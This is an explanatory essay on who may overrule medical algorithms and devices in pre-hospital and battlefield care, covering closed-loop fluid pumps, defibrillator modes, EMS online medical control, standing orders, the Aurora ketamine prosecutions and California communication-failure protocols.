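# Who May Overrule a Medical Algorithm in the Field: the Medic, the Remote Physician or the Commander

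## Medic, remote physician, commander and device: who decides what

Medical algorithms for the field are computer programs that help treat sick or injured people outside a hospital, such as in an ambulance, at the roadside or on a battlefield. Some only recommend a treatment, while others measure the patient and deliver the treatment themselves. The automated external defibrillators found in airports and schools, for example, read the heart's electrical rhythm and can give a shock. Pumps that set their own infusion rate for a bleeding casualty are still experimental; *A Closed Loop Resuscitation System Driven by Non-invasive Parameters Restores Perfusion* (Poropatich, 2026) describes one tested in pigs. The patient is usually unable to object and often no doctor is present, so ambulance services and armed forces have to decide who may overrule the machine.

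Suppose a soldier with a blast wound to the pelvis is in haemorrhagic shock, meaning he has lost so much blood that his organs no longer get enough oxygen. A medic has packed the wound and connected him to a pump that adjusts the flow of fluid to his blood pressure. Twenty minutes later his blood pressure looks acceptable, but the pump is running faster, the dressing is soaking through and the soldier is becoming confused. The medic suspects that the fluid is making the bleeding worse, since rising pressure can push out a fresh clot, and wants to stop the pump. A physician on a satellite link that drops every few minutes sees the pressure readings and wants the pump to continue. The commander needs the vehicle the soldier is lying in.

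The case is invented, but it combines real elements. In *Evaluation of Remote Telemedicine Support and Physiological Closed Loop Control*, Vliet, Fisher and colleagues had medics work with both a remote clinician and a self-adjusting fluid system during a simulated casualty evacuation.

### The separate powers

"Authority" over the soldier covers at least seven separate powers, which different people can hold, so asking who has it gets no useful answer.

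| Power | Meaning | In the soldier's case |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion that the other person may disregard | The physician recommends more fluid |
| Authorise | Give the permission without which an action may not begin | A physician or a written instruction permits the medic to use the pump |
| Start | Begin the action | The medic connects the line and switches the pump on |
| Stop | End an action under way, or cancel one about to happen | The medic halts the flow |
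| Reverse | Undo what the action has done | Nobody can simply take the fluid back; the medic can only treat its effects |
| Set the target | Choose the value the device pursues | Somebody chose the blood pressure at which the pump slows down |
| Decide where the patient goes | Choose the destination, the vehicle and the time | The commander releases the vehicle or keeps it |

Countermanding a device means stopping or reversing an action that it has recommended, scheduled or begun. A medic can stop a pump in a second, but cannot take back fluid already in the circulation or a shock that has already passed through the heart. The right to countermand is therefore most useful before the action or early in it, when a physician on a bad link is least likely to be on the line.

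One person may also authorise a treatment that another starts. Some ambulance crews, for example, need a physician's order by radio before they give certain treatments. The commander may have no say over the pump but still determine whether the soldier reaches a surgeon in time.

Setting out the claims like this resolves part of the dispute. The commander's claim concerns the vehicle, and the medic could stop the pump whoever has the vehicle. The remaining dispute is about the physician's wish that the pump continue. The medic may stop the pump if that wish is advice, but not if it is an order.

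### Advisory systems and closed-loop devices

An advisory system recommends an action for a person to carry out, while a closed-loop device measures the patient and adjusts the treatment itself. The US Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides a closed-loop device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, such as a pump, that delivers the treatment. When the pump gives fluid, for example, the patient's blood pressure changes, the sensor measures the change, and the algorithm calculates the next adjustment.

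The US Army Institute of Surgical Research has a pump much like the soldier's. *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller* (Snider, Vega and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software infuses a known volume, measures how far the mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) rises, and uses regression models to estimate how much more volume the patient needs to reach the target pressure. It then sets a flow rate meant to raise the pressure by about 6 mmHg a minute.

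Simple proportion can stand in for the regression models to show the logic. If 100 millilitres raise the pressure by 4 mmHg, a climb of 6 mmHg a minute calls for 150 millilitres a minute. If a clot then gives way and the same 100 millilitres raise the pressure by only 2 mmHg, the calculated rate doubles to 300 millilitres a minute. That may be the right response for a patient who has simply lost a lot of blood, and Snider and colleagues wanted a controller that could keep up with active bleeding. But the calculation doesn't account for where the fluid is going. The controller's only goal was to reach the target pressure, which leaves out the medic's worry about the soaked dressing.

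Someone has to choose the target. Snider and colleagues used 65 mmHg, their conversion of a US military trauma guideline that asks for a systolic pressure (the peak of each beat) of 100 mmHg. The guideline deliberately keeps the pressure below normal while a casualty may still be bleeding. Another team's algorithm, described in *Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport* (2024), aimed for a mean pressure above 60 mmHg and a heart rate below 110. Two competent teams set different targets for the same condition, and a medic switching on either pump would be carrying out a decision made in a laboratory long before.

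How far the medic can depart from that decision depends on the design. Snider and colleagues distinguish provider-in-loop systems, in which the user regulates the controller's output, from closed-loop systems, which calculate and carry out every step until somebody stops them. They also describe hybrids, which normally run as closed loops but let the user override a flow rate or change the target without a restart. The soldier's medic would want a hybrid. A medic who disagrees with a plain closed loop about how much fluid to give can only stop it from giving any. With a hybrid, the medic and the physician might settle on a lower target.

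Developers are moving in different directions on human involvement. MHSRS's *PACCMAN + ARCHER* (2026), a set of slides from a US military research symposium, presents progress as moving away from a system that calls for a dose and waits for the provider to press the button. The University of Pittsburgh has moved the other way, according to Procyk in *Pitt Event Hosts AI, Defense and Critical Care Experts*. Its earlier system, ReFit, is an automated closed loop that depends on a catheter in an artery, and its successor, CRUISE, is semi-autonomous and leaves decisions to a person.

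A medic who pulls off a blood-pressure sensor to stop an automated drug pump may leave it running at a fixed rate. In an example from FDA guidance, a device that loses its sensor while delivering a drug can alert the user and continue at a predetermined level, which is often safer than stopping abruptly. The guidance recommends that this fallback never impede the user from taking over. It also recommends that the device show how much drug the patient has received and why the mode changed, and that it prompt the user to enter what they gave in the meantime before automatic control resumes. The guidance further suggests building limits on rate and total dose into the controller, which would let the manufacturer overrule the algorithm in advance.

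### How a defibrillator divides the choice

A defibrillator's shock can end ventricular fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering of the heart that pumps no blood, but it can also cause a dangerous rhythm in a patient who does not have one. ZOLL's *AED Pro Operator's Guide* (2019) describes a model for professional rescuers that normally starts in semiautomatic mode. Its software analyses the heart rhythm through two pads on the chest. If the software finds a shockable rhythm, the device displays SHOCK ADVISED, charges itself and flashes a button, which the rescuer has 30 seconds to press before the device disarms. Otherwise, the device displays NO SHOCK ADVISED, does not charge, and prompts the rescuer to give chest compressions.

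The rescuer in this mode can refuse a shock by doing nothing, but can force one only by switching to manual mode. This requires holding down two unlabelled keys together for at least three seconds and then selecting the mode. The rescuer then reads the trace, charges the device and presses the shock button. ZOLL reserves manual mode for staff trained in advanced life support, and even they cannot change the shock energy during a rescue. The default energies for an adult are 120, 150 and then 200 joules. Some versions of the device have no manual mode, so whoever buys the defibrillator may already have decided that nobody at the patient's side can overrule it when it advises against a shock.

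Fully automatic defibrillators deliver the shock without any action by the user, according to FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*. On the automatic version of the AED 3, a voice counts down from three before the device shocks the patient, according to the manual from ZOLL (2025). If the rescuer does nothing, the automatic version delivers the shock, while the semiautomatic version does not. Who holds power over the decision therefore depends as much on what happens when nobody intervenes as on who may intervene. This default matters more when the person with the right to object is remote and the satellite link is failing.

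General Electric sold a different defibrillator that was also called the AED Pro, and its manual gives a role to the medical director, the physician who oversees an ambulance service. According to *Performing a Rescue*, the director determines the shock energy before any rescue. The user, who may never have met the director, may override the device during a rescue by changing its mode.

### What each of them can know

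The medic can examine the soldier directly. The *TCCC Guidelines* (2026), the US military's rules for treating casualties under combat conditions, direct the medic to look first for an altered mental state without a brain injury, or a weak or absent pulse at the wrist. The medic can check for both just by talking to the soldier and feeling his wrist. The medic also knows things that no instrument on the scene records, such as how fast the dressing is filling with blood or whether the line in the arm has slipped. But the medic may lack experience of caring for casualties in the hours after the first treatment, or of complications that a hospital specialist sees every week.

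The physician has that experience and can think without being under fire, but learns about this soldier only second-hand, through the medic's words or a few transmitted numbers, some of them minutes old. The commander may know nothing about blood pressure but knows which road is open, whether another vehicle is coming and who else is wounded. None of that appears on the physician's screen, and the medic may have heard only part of it.

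A device can act only on what its sensors measure. A defibrillator reads electrical activity and cannot detect a pulse, so ZOLL tells users to check for one by hand even when the screen shows a heart rate. A pump driven by blood pressure has a subtler weakness, because heart rate and blood pressure can mask serious blood loss until it is too late to act (Li, 2026). Li's *New Artificial Intelligence Tool Predicts Hemorrhagic Shock for Injured Warfighters* describes software meant to detect the loss earlier from a sensor on the hand. Better sensors will narrow this gap, but FDA warns of a wider one, that accepted care may rest on a full assessment of the patient where the algorithm uses a single measurement.

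Closed-loop control can also hide a patient's deterioration. A pump that holds blood pressure steady keeps the pressure alarm from sounding, even if the patient is getting worse. The sign of trouble is then a rising flow rate, which is why FDA recommends that the display show current and past delivery. In the soldier's case, the physician sees an acceptable pressure, while the medic sees the pump's flow rate rising to maintain it. Each could reason well from the information they have and reach opposite conclusions. Sending the flow rate to the physician over the link would do more to resolve the disagreement than a ruling on rank.

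A medic's knowledge of a patient can also fade while a device runs the treatment. The FDA guidance lists several hazards for people who supervise automation, including automation bias (believing the machine without checking) and loss of situational awareness. A medic who has left the pump running while treating three other casualties still has the right to stop it, but may no longer know enough about the patient to use that right well.

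A person without medical authority can also defeat an algorithm. ZOLL's guide requires all movement by stretcher or vehicle to stop while the defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm, so a commander who orders the vehicle to keep driving prevents the device from reaching a reliable result.

### Scope of practice, and who answers for the result

Being right about the patient does not by itself give anyone the authority to act. Scope of practice is the set of treatments that a clinician may legally give. For US ambulance staff, the usual reference is the *National EMS Scope of Practice Model* (2021), published by NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. It binds only in states that adopt it, and the armed services train and authorise their own medics. Under the model, a person may use a skill only if they have been educated in it, certified as competent, licensed by the state to perform it, and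 credentialed, which means permitted by the local medical director. An off-duty paramedic at an accident in another jurisdiction usually lacks credentialing there, and would break the rules by performing an advanced procedure that is routine at home.

The model allows all four levels of ambulance staff to use automated and semi-automated defibrillators, down to the emergency medical responder, who is often a firefighter or lifeguard with brief training. Only paramedics may defibrillate manually. Because the software interprets the rhythm, more people may give a shock, but still only paramedics may substitute their own judgement. An emergency medical technician, two levels below a paramedic, who sees NO SHOCK ADVISED but is sure that the trace shows fibrillation has no legal way to give a manual shock, even if the device can deliver one.

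A similar division could apply to automatic blood pumps. The model lists maintaining a blood infusion as a paramedic skill, but its expert panel deliberately left the rules for portable technologies, such as transport ventilators and patient-controlled painkiller pumps, to local medical directors. Those directors would presumably have to decide whether a less qualified attendant may look after a pump that adjusts the infusion itself.

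Authority to make a decision is separate from responsibility for it. NHTSA's model distinguishes scope of practice, which covers what a person is allowed to do, from the standard of care, which covers whether they did the right thing and did it properly. Under the model, acting outside one's scope is a criminal offence, while falling short of the standard of care, by acting or failing to act, may lead to civil liability. A paramedic who leaves a defibrillator in semiautomatic mode is within scope but may still have to explain why they did not deliver a manual shock.

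Under the model, ambulance staff hold their own licences and answer for their own acts, contrary to the common belief that they work "under the physician's license". The medical director answers for the quality of oversight, and can restrict or withdraw a person's credential. A director can therefore forbid overrides without being answerable for any single one that goes wrong. Manufacturers assign responsibility in their own favour. General Electric's *Performing a Rescue* (2007) states that a rescuer who enters manual mode takes responsibility for identifying the rhythm and giving the shock. That statement would not settle a court case, but it does show that responsibility tends to shift to the person who overrules a machine.

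Under the civilian test, the question for a medic who stopped the pump would be whether a reasonable medic, seeing that dressing and that confusion, would have done the same. If the medic had left it running and the soldier had bled to death, the inquiry would also have to examine the physician who advised continuing and the people who chose the target pressure and decided whether anyone at the soldier's side could change it.

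## Ambulance crews and the hospital physician on the radio

Civilian ambulance services in the United States have worked with remote physicians since the 1970s. Under an arrangement called online medical control, a hospital physician gives a crew real-time orders by radio or telephone, whereas the expert on the US military's teleconsultation line only advises. The rules on who may give a crew orders, and when a paramedic may decline them, are the closest precedent for deciding how much weight a software recommendation should carry.

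### Who gives the orders

The standards organisation ASTM calls the legal idea behind the system "delegated practice". Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Qualifications, Responsibilities, and Authority of Individuals and Institutions* (2022), only physicians hold a licence to practise medicine, so ambulance staff must act under a physician's direction. The medical director gives that direction in advance by writing the protocols, setting the training and deciding who may work, while the online physician gives it during a call about one patient.

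In most systems the emergency doctors on duty answer calls from ambulance crews, and some of them know little about ambulance work (Rubin, *Medical Control*, 2016). Bernard Heilicser, medical director of an ambulance system in Illinois, writes in *Case Studies in EMS Medical Control* that a technician or a nurse may take the call, but that the emergency physician on duty is responsible "whether in the radio room or not". A doctor can therefore be responsible for a direction they never heard. By contrast, Massachusetts regulations allow only licensed, credentialed physicians to give online direction and require every call to be recorded.

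Under ASTM's standard, the physician providing medical direction has a legal doctor-patient relationship with the patient as soon as someone requests an advanced life support crew and a dispatcher sends one, even if the physician does not yet know of the emergency. The paramedic manages the patient as that physician's agent, which is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's position that ambulance staff hold their own licences. ASTM first approved its standard in 1988, and the language of delegation may reflect that. The difference is smaller in practice because ASTM also holds all ambulance staff medically accountable for their own actions, so on either view both the physician and the paramedic may have to answer for a bad order.

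### From "mother-may-I" to standing orders

Early paramedics called the hospital about nearly everything. Mark Mosier, who worked in Oregon and Washington, told Rubin that he had to ask before giving nitroglycerin or aspirin, and called it "a mother-may-I system". Sharon King became a paramedic in Arkansas in 1986, when her service had no written protocols. She recalled that there was little discussion on the radio and that crews ended up doing whatever the physician wanted.

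By the mid-1990s, standing orders, which are written instructions that let a paramedic give a treatment without calling a physician, had made crews much more independent. In 1996 NHTSA warned in its *EMS Agenda for the Future* that long conversations between crews and emergency doctors were delaying patients' arrival at hospital. Bryan Bledsoe, an emergency physician and former paramedic, went further in a 2002 editorial titled "Adios, Rampart: Give Medical Control the Boot". (Rampart was the hospital that the paramedics radioed in the 1970s television drama *Emergency!*) He argued that bold, medically sound standing orders cost less and worked faster than real-time control, and that systematic review afterwards would catch substandard treatment.

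Research of the period broadly supported him. *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls* (Rai, Tennyson and Marshall, 2020) summarises earlier studies in which care by protocol was at least as good as care by radio in urban systems. A call took about four minutes of a physician's time and delayed the patient's arrival at hospital. In one of the studies, crews gave 86 per cent of treatments under standing orders, and the overall paramedic error rate was 0.6 per cent. Most of this evidence dates from the late 1980s and the 1990s and concerns care that a director can write down in advance.

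Some care is hard to write into a standing order. Mohamud Daya, medical director of an Oregon fire service, gave Rubin the example of a sedative that lowers blood pressure. The protocol permits it at a systolic pressure of 100 or above, and the patient's is 101. The full dose of 2.5 or 5 milligrams is within the rules, but Daya would want the paramedic to start with about 1 milligram and see what happens. A standing order with a threshold doesn't account for how close the patient is to it unless whoever wrote the order thought of that. The same is true of a simple algorithm.

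Standing orders also changed when the physician exercises control. Under the old system, a doctor could stop a treatment before it began. Under Bledsoe's, the medical director decides beforehand which treatments are acceptable and reviews them afterwards, but nobody can overrule the paramedic during the emergency unless the paramedic calls. Jullette Saussy, a former medical director for New Orleans and Washington, DC, thought crews should always be able to call a doctor. She told Rubin that she could tell from a paramedic's voice how sick the patient was, and that her heart sank when crews said they had no doctor to call at any hour.

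### What crews still call about

Rai and colleagues listened to a year of recorded calls to physicians to find out what ambulance crews still called about once standing orders covered routine work. Their group at the University of Massachusetts oversees services that respond to more than 120,000 calls a year. In 2016 its dedicated telephone line received 519 calls from 17 services, averaging 3.06 minutes. Rai and colleagues estimated that crews called the line on less than one per cent of responses.

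The study covered only the telephone line, but crews could also radio the emergency department they were heading for, so the true share of responses that involved a physician was probably higher. The study reports a mean of 2.04 calls a day, but 519 calls over 366 days comes to about 1.4. The published distribution starts at one call a day, so the higher figure seems to leave out days without calls. The whole year's calls took 26.6 hours.

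The largest group of calls, 167 or 32.3 per cent, were about patients who refused treatment or transport. Crews in this system could accept a refusal on their own, but had to call if they had already begun invasive care, for example if a diabetic patient woke up after an injection of sugar and wanted to stay at home. Another 12.4 per cent of calls were about what level of ambulance a patient needed for a transfer between hospitals, and 7.9 per cent were about ventilators or sedation, usually also for transfers. Crews asked for medication orders in 122 calls, the closest equivalent in the data to the old request for permission.

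The physicians spoke directly to the patient in 48 of the refusal calls, and only five patients then changed their decision. A medical control supervisor in Suffolk County, New York, told Rubin that in a larger operation, physicians and crews persuaded about 20 per cent of refusing patients to go to hospital, and a third of those were admitted. The physician in these calls mostly helps to judge whether the patient understands the risk. That judgement depends on conversation, and a protocol is poorly suited to it.

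San Diego County is now removing some of the remaining compulsory calls. In California a base hospital is one designated to give crews online medical control, and county policy requires crews to contact it in many situations. Under pilot projects that began in March 2026, the county suspends part of that requirement if the crew is taking the patient to a hospital in the same pilot and notifies that hospital by the pilot's own method, according to Koenig and Parr (2026), in *EMS Delivery System Redesign Update*. The pilots are mainly about telling the hospital that a patient is coming. Crews must still contact the base hospital when:

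- they are taking the patient to a hospital outside their own pilot;
- the chosen hospital has no capacity, for instance because it is diverting ambulances;
- a patient who meets the county's contact criteria is staying behind, either against medical advice or because the crew is releasing them at the scene;
- a patient refuses treatment or transport and the crew judges the risk of a poor outcome to be high;
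- a patient asks to go to a hospital that cannot manage their condition;
- the crew wants direction or advice about the patient's condition, treatment or destination;
- a patient meets the criteria for a trauma or burn centre and is going to a hospital outside the pilot;
- the crew wants a physician to pronounce a death;
- the incident involves several patients, including mass-casualty incidents.

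Most of the items on this list concern where the patient goes, or whether the patient receives any further care. None names a drug or a procedure, and treatment comes up only where the crew chooses to ask. A wrong decision to leave someone at home is hard to discover and reverse. If the county applied the same thinking to medical software, it would worry less about an algorithm that proposes a standard drug than about one that recommends leaving a patient behind.

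### When the crew and the physician disagree

An order can be unclear, unlawful or apparently harmful, and a paramedic has a different answer to each.

Unclear orders are common enough that experienced paramedics plan for them. Matt Giacopelli, a paramedic in Pennsylvania, described physicians who order drugs that the ambulance doesn't carry and ask questions the crew has already answered. Saussy's advice was to report what the crew has done and what it would like to do next, and never to ask "What do you want me to do?" A physician who hears a specific proposal can answer yes or no, which survives a bad radio channel better than a string of instructions. If the order is still ambiguous, the paramedic can ask again and in the meantime keep to the protocol. (The rules are different when the crew cannot reach the hospital at all.)

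An order outside the paramedic's scope of practice is simpler, because no physician, however senior, can enlarge that scope by radio. The paramedic has to decline, explain why, and ask for a permitted treatment. Southern Arizona's regional protocol, SAEMS's *Healthcare Provider on Scene* (1996, last revised in 2023), forbids paramedics to follow any request from a physician at the scene that falls outside the state's scope of practice.

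The hard case is a lawful order that the paramedic believes will hurt the patient. The usual remedy is to call back with the missing facts. In one of Heilicser's cases, a woman of 50 with moderate breathing difficulty wanted to go to the hospital her insurance covered, 15 minutes away. Medical control directed the crew to one three minutes away, but she said she would rather have no treatment than go there. The crew called again to repeat its concern, and medical control told it to have her sign a refusal form and leave her to make her own way. Heilicser thought this protected the crew and the hospital on paper but did nothing for the woman, who would then travel by taxi or stay at home. If she was going to collapse on the longer journey, it was better that she be in an ambulance.

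Another of his cases shows how much a physician on the radio can miss. Paramedics were resuscitating an 80-year-old man on the floor of a nursing-home dining room when a nurse told them he had a valid do-not-resuscitate order. They contacted medical control, hoping for permission to stop. Heilicser, who had come to the call as a volunteer firefighter, noticed diced hot dogs on the tray beside the patient. A paramedic looked into the airway and saw a piece lodged there, Heilicser pulled it out with forceps, and the man's pulse returned. The patient left hospital three days later. A physician relying on the crew's accurate radio report could reasonably have let them stop, not knowing that the man had choked.

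San Francisco has a detailed procedure for disputes between paramedics. The San Francisco EMS Agency's *Physician On-Scene* (2026), a draft policy that had no effective date when it was circulated, restates it. A paramedic who believes that a colleague is about to harm a patient through negligence or a breach of policy immediately contacts the base hospital physician. Until the physician decides, the "most conservative patient-based decision" prevails. Everyone stays and works under the physician's direction, and the physician may put the objecting paramedic in charge, even in another agency's ambulance. The objecting paramedic then files a report within 24 hours.

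This works because the physician is not a party to the dispute. When the paramedic's dispute is with the physician, the draft provides no comparable neutral party on the radio, since it gives the base hospital physician "final authority over patient care decisions". The paramedic still has physical control of the treatment. A physician on the radio cannot push a syringe, so a paramedic can withhold an ordered drug by doing nothing, whereas giving a forbidden one means actively breaking the rules. Withholding is still risky, because the medical director may suspend the paramedic and, if the drug was needed, the delay may harm the patient. But obeying does not guarantee protection for someone who holds their own licence, and a paramedic who refuses an order, states the finding behind the refusal on a recorded line and asks for another physician has at least left evidence of a reason.

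### Another physician at the scene

A doctor who happens to be passing can examine the patient, which the base hospital physician cannot do, but crews take orders from such a doctor only on conditions. Under the San Francisco draft, a physician with a California licence may help and make suggestions while the paramedics stay in control, ask the base physician for permission to give direct medical advice, or take full responsibility for the patient. A doctor who takes full responsibility must sign for every order, travel to the hospital with the patient and stay until another physician takes over. The paramedics ask for proof of the licence before accepting either of the last two roles, and even a doctor in full charge cannot direct them beyond their scope of practice. If they have concerns about the doctor's instructions, they call the base hospital.

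In southern Arizona, the choice rests more explicitly with the physician on the radio. A paramedic may follow an on-scene doctor's orders only after contacting medical direction and getting an order to do so. The radio physician can accept the on-scene doctor, refuse, or speak to them directly. If the on-scene doctor is the patient's own, ASTM would have the crew defer to orders that fit the system's protocols, and put the two physicians in touch when the orders differ.

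A cardiologist who is with a patient in cardiac arrest needs permission to direct care from the base physician, an emergency doctor who may never have met either of them. The justification is that the crew can't judge a stranger's competence in two minutes, while the base physician already belongs to a system that has checked their credentials and records their orders. The licensing check also tests accountability more than skill. Under San Francisco's draft, an eminent surgeon licensed only in another state has the same role as an off-duty nurse, and may offer suggestions but may not assume medical management. If a patient is bleeding heavily and there is no time to verify the doctor or contact the base hospital, the draft says the crew should do what is best for the patient, which may mean leaving for the hospital at once.

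### The ketamine prosecutions in Aurora

The criminal case over Elijah McClain's death shows who may be held responsible when a treatment goes wrong. In the summer of 2019, police in Aurora, a suburb of Denver, stopped McClain, a 23-year-old massage therapist, after a caller reported him as suspicious. Officers forced him to the ground and put him in a neck hold, and he briefly lost consciousness. Two fire department paramedics, Jeremy Cooper and Peter Cichuniec, arrived a few minutes later. Officers told them that McClain was "definitely on something" and had shown "crazy" strength. The paramedics concluded that he had "excited delirium", a supposed state of extreme agitation that several medical organisations have since rejected as a diagnosis, and Cooper injected him with 500 milligrams of the anaesthetic ketamine. McClain stopped breathing, and doctors declared him brain dead a few days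 later.

The dispute was about protocol and training rather than an order given over the radio. Both paramedics testified that the dose was 5 milligrams per kilogram, and both overestimated the patient's weight.

| Weight used | Dose at 5 mg per kg |
|---|---|
| McClain's actual weight, 143 pounds (65 kg) | 325 mg |
| Cichuniec's estimate, 187 pounds (85 kg) | 425 mg |
| Cooper's estimate, about 220 pounds (100 kg) | 500 mg |

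Cichuniec said that McClain's agitation justified raising the dose from 425 to 500 milligrams. Other evidence contradicted him on whether the protocol allowed the increase. There was also testimony that McClain was calmer when the paramedics treated him than he had been during the struggle. Neither paramedic spoke to him or took his pulse before the injection, although their training called for both.

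In 2023 a jury found both men guilty of criminally negligent homicide, and only Cichuniec guilty of assault by unlawfully administering a drug. A judge later sentenced Cooper to 14 months in a work-release programme and four years of probation, and Cichuniec left prison in 2024 when a judge reduced his sentence to probation, according to Reuters' *Colorado court orders retrial for paramedics in Elijah McClain case* (2026). A jury also convicted one of three police officers of criminally negligent homicide, and the other two were acquitted.

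On appeal, Cichuniec argued that he had not caused the death because Cooper, the chief medic on the scene, had the final say and gave the injection, while he himself had at most agreed. The Colorado Court of Appeals rejected this argument on 4 June 2026. Judge Jones's opinion in *People v. Cichuniec* (2026) cites evidence that the two decided jointly and that Cichuniec told a medic to draw up the 500 milligrams. The court added that, as the ranking officer, Cichuniec could reasonably be thought to have had "the authority to override Cooper's assessment", so a power he never used became part of the case against him. The court found the evidence sufficient but did not call it overwhelming.

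The appeals court nevertheless reversed both homicide convictions because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong standard. According to Colorado Lawyer's *People v. Cichuniec* (2026), the jurors asked during deliberations for a definition of the standard of care, and the judge told them to use the words' ordinary meanings. That left them to compare the paramedics with an ordinary reasonable person. The appeals court held that the right comparison was with a reasonable paramedic in Aurora in 2019 treating a person in McClain's condition. It upheld Cichuniec's assault conviction, even though the jury had acquitted Cooper, who gave the injection, of the same charge. Colorado's attorney general has vowed to appeal to the state supreme court, which could delay any new trials (Peipert, Brown and Gruver, 2026, *What to know about new trials ordered for two paramedics*).

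Following a protocol would have helped the defendants only as evidence of what a reasonable paramedic would do. EMS1, a trade publication, describes the test as what such a paramedic would have done "with that information, training and protocol". The later rejection of excited delirium does not settle whether relying on it in 2019 was negligent. If a medic follows a software recommendation that turns out to be faulty, a Colorado court using this test would presumably ask what a careful medic would have made of the recommendation at the time, given the patient in front of them.

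Software would not necessarily have saved McClain. Given Cooper's guess of 100 kilograms, a dose calculator would have returned 500 milligrams, and the dose would have seemed more authoritative coming from a machine. The calculator might have rejected the extra 75 milligrams for agitation, but someone would still have had to question the weight to catch the larger error.

### Where an algorithm's advice would rank

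Two professional bodies have recently set out who should be in charge when software is used in emergency care, and their positions are hard to reconcile. A group of emergency medicine organisations wants emergency physicians to "retain authority for patient care decisions", according to ACEP's *Statement of Principles* (2026), approved in July. The group also wants physicians to lead the governance of AI tools, and clinicians, vendors and institutions to share accountability for outcomes that AI has influenced. State ambulance officials place more responsibility on the person using the tool. Under NASEMSO's *Artificial Intelligence Use In EMS* (2025), ambulance clinicians remain fully accountable for the accuracy of care and documentation, and AI errors "never absolve" them.

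If a service adopted both statements, the physician would hold the authority and the paramedic would carry the blame. This is partly because the statements were written for different settings. ACEP's principles do not mention paramedics, and NASEMSO's guidance is mostly about software that drafts patient records, with clinical advice as a future possibility. It is fair to expect the paramedic who was there to check a drafted record, but much less fair to hold them fully responsible for a blood-loss estimate derived from a waveform that no human can read. ACEP's principle of shared accountability is better for such cases. The word "never" is also hard to reconcile with the Colorado ruling, under which people are judged by the circumstances known to them. NASEMSO also proposes logging every suggestion the software makes and what the clinician accepts or edits, which would help in any inquiry.

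Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians across the United States, who raised concerns about legal exposure, reliability and the loss of professional autonomy. When software recommends one thing and the patient's appearance suggests another, what the clinician should do depends on which existing kind of instruction the software's advice most resembles.

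A physician's order is the worst fit for an algorithm's output. The physician on the radio holds a licence, answers for the order and can be asked to reconsider. San Francisco's draft lets paramedics take direction only from the base hospital physician or a qualified doctor at the scene, and an algorithm is neither. People without a medical licence do already pass on directions, like the nurse who answers Heilicser's radio, and ASTM's definition of direct medical control provides for authorised staff who work under a physician's direction. But unlike an algorithm, the nurse can hear doubt in the paramedic's voice and fetch the doctor. A hospital that wanted its software's output to carry a physician's authority would need a physician who sees the output, can change it and puts their name to it, and the order would then be the physician's.

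A standing order suits some software better. A medical director could approve an algorithm in writing for a defined group of patients and treatments, much as directors already approve the use of automated defibrillators. ASTM describes standing orders as "strictly defined", and a fixed rule meets that description because the director can read it and know what it will recommend. The director can't review in advance every recommendation from a model trained on data, so approval would have to rest on testing and on limits, such as a maximum dose and a list of patients for whom the crew must not use the model. A closed-loop pump needs this kind of approval most because it acts without waiting for anyone to agree.

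Jurisdictions disagree about how binding protocols are, so calling an algorithm a standing order doesn't settle whether a paramedic may ignore it. Nevada Division of Public and Behavioral Health (2026) tells its paramedics that "Protocols describe what you may do, not what you must do." Under San Francisco's draft, staff may not deviate from the treatment protocols without specific permission from the agency's medical director or a designee. The same algorithm, approved in the same words, would be optional in Nevada and close to compulsory in San Francisco. A medical director who adopts an algorithm should therefore state that a paramedic may decline its advice because of a finding at the bedside, and specify which findings require a physician.

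Without such approval, the algorithm's advice has the same standing as a colleague's opinion. It is much like advice from the out-of-state surgeon in San Francisco, who may only make suggestions, even when better informed than everyone else present. The paramedic should weigh the advice and remains responsible for what happens next. The Aurora case is a warning against treating this as a formality, since Cichuniec said he had gone along with a colleague.

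The comparison with a colleague fails when crews disagree with the software. If they had to call the base hospital over every disagreement, they would soon be making the calls for permission that standing orders abolished, and some might accept bad advice because accepting it is quicker. San Francisco's interim rule, that the most conservative decision prevails until the physician answers, is also little help when a device is already treating the patient. For the soldier on the pump, either stopping or continuing the fluid could be called conservative. San Diego's list suggests a workable limit. Crews would have to call when the software advises withholding care or leaving a patient behind, and paramedics would otherwise use their own judgement, with a physician available to anyone who wants one.

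## When a paramedic cannot reach the hospital: two opposite county rules in California

A paramedic who needs an order may be unable to get one because a hill blocks the signal, a battery dies or the nurse at the hospital is busy with another ambulance. Section 100096.03 of Title 22 of California's regulations covers such cases. It requires the medical director of each local emergency medical services agency, most of which are county bodies, to set criteria for starting "specified emergency treatments" under standing orders or during a communication failure. The regulation does not list the treatments or define a failure, but it requires a physician or specially authorised nurse to review afterwards what paramedics did.

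When paramedics cannot reach the hospital, San Diego County lets them give many treatments that normally need the hospital's order. Yolo County, west of Sacramento, tells them to withhold such treatments until they reach a physician.

### San Diego: treat first, report afterwards

San Diego County EMS's *2025-2026 Protocol Packet* (2025) sorts treatments into three classes. Crews give most treatments under standing orders. Some need a base hospital order, which a specially trained nurse can give over the hospital's radio. Others need a base hospital physician order, which only a physician can make, though the nurse may relay it.

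When contact fails, a crew follows the steps in San Diego County EMS's *Communications Failure* (2025):

1. The crew tries to reach a base hospital by voice and cannot establish or keep contact.
2. If the radio channels are merely busy, the crew makes reasonable attempts to reach more than one base hospital before declaring a failure.
3. The crew judges whether a delay in treatment may jeopardise the patient.
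4. If it may, the crew can give any treatment in the standing-order or base-hospital-order class, to an adult or a child.
5. The crew tries again at the scene or on the way, and may go on treating until it gets through or the patient arrives.
6. As soon as contact returns, the person who gave the treatment reports to the base hospital by voice. That person also sends the county a form within 24 hours.

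A failure can mean a weak signal, broken equipment, a "system busy" tone or unintelligible speech. The policy also lists other ways to send a message, including a mobile phone, a relay by the dispatch centre and the receiving hospital's own radio channel. The dispatch centre passes on only how ill the patient is and where the ambulance is going, so the paramedic cannot get an order through it.

The permission does not cover treatments that need a physician's order. In San Diego County EMS's *Draft Policy Public Comments Received* (2024), Christopher Kahn listed what this excluded under the December 2023 protocols. Without such an order, crews could not use a dialysis patient's surgically created blood vessel to give immediately lifesaving treatment, give a synchronised shock to a child whose heart was racing dangerously, or pronounce most deaths. Kahn also raised the possibility of letting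 physicians outside the base hospital system give directions when no base hospital could.

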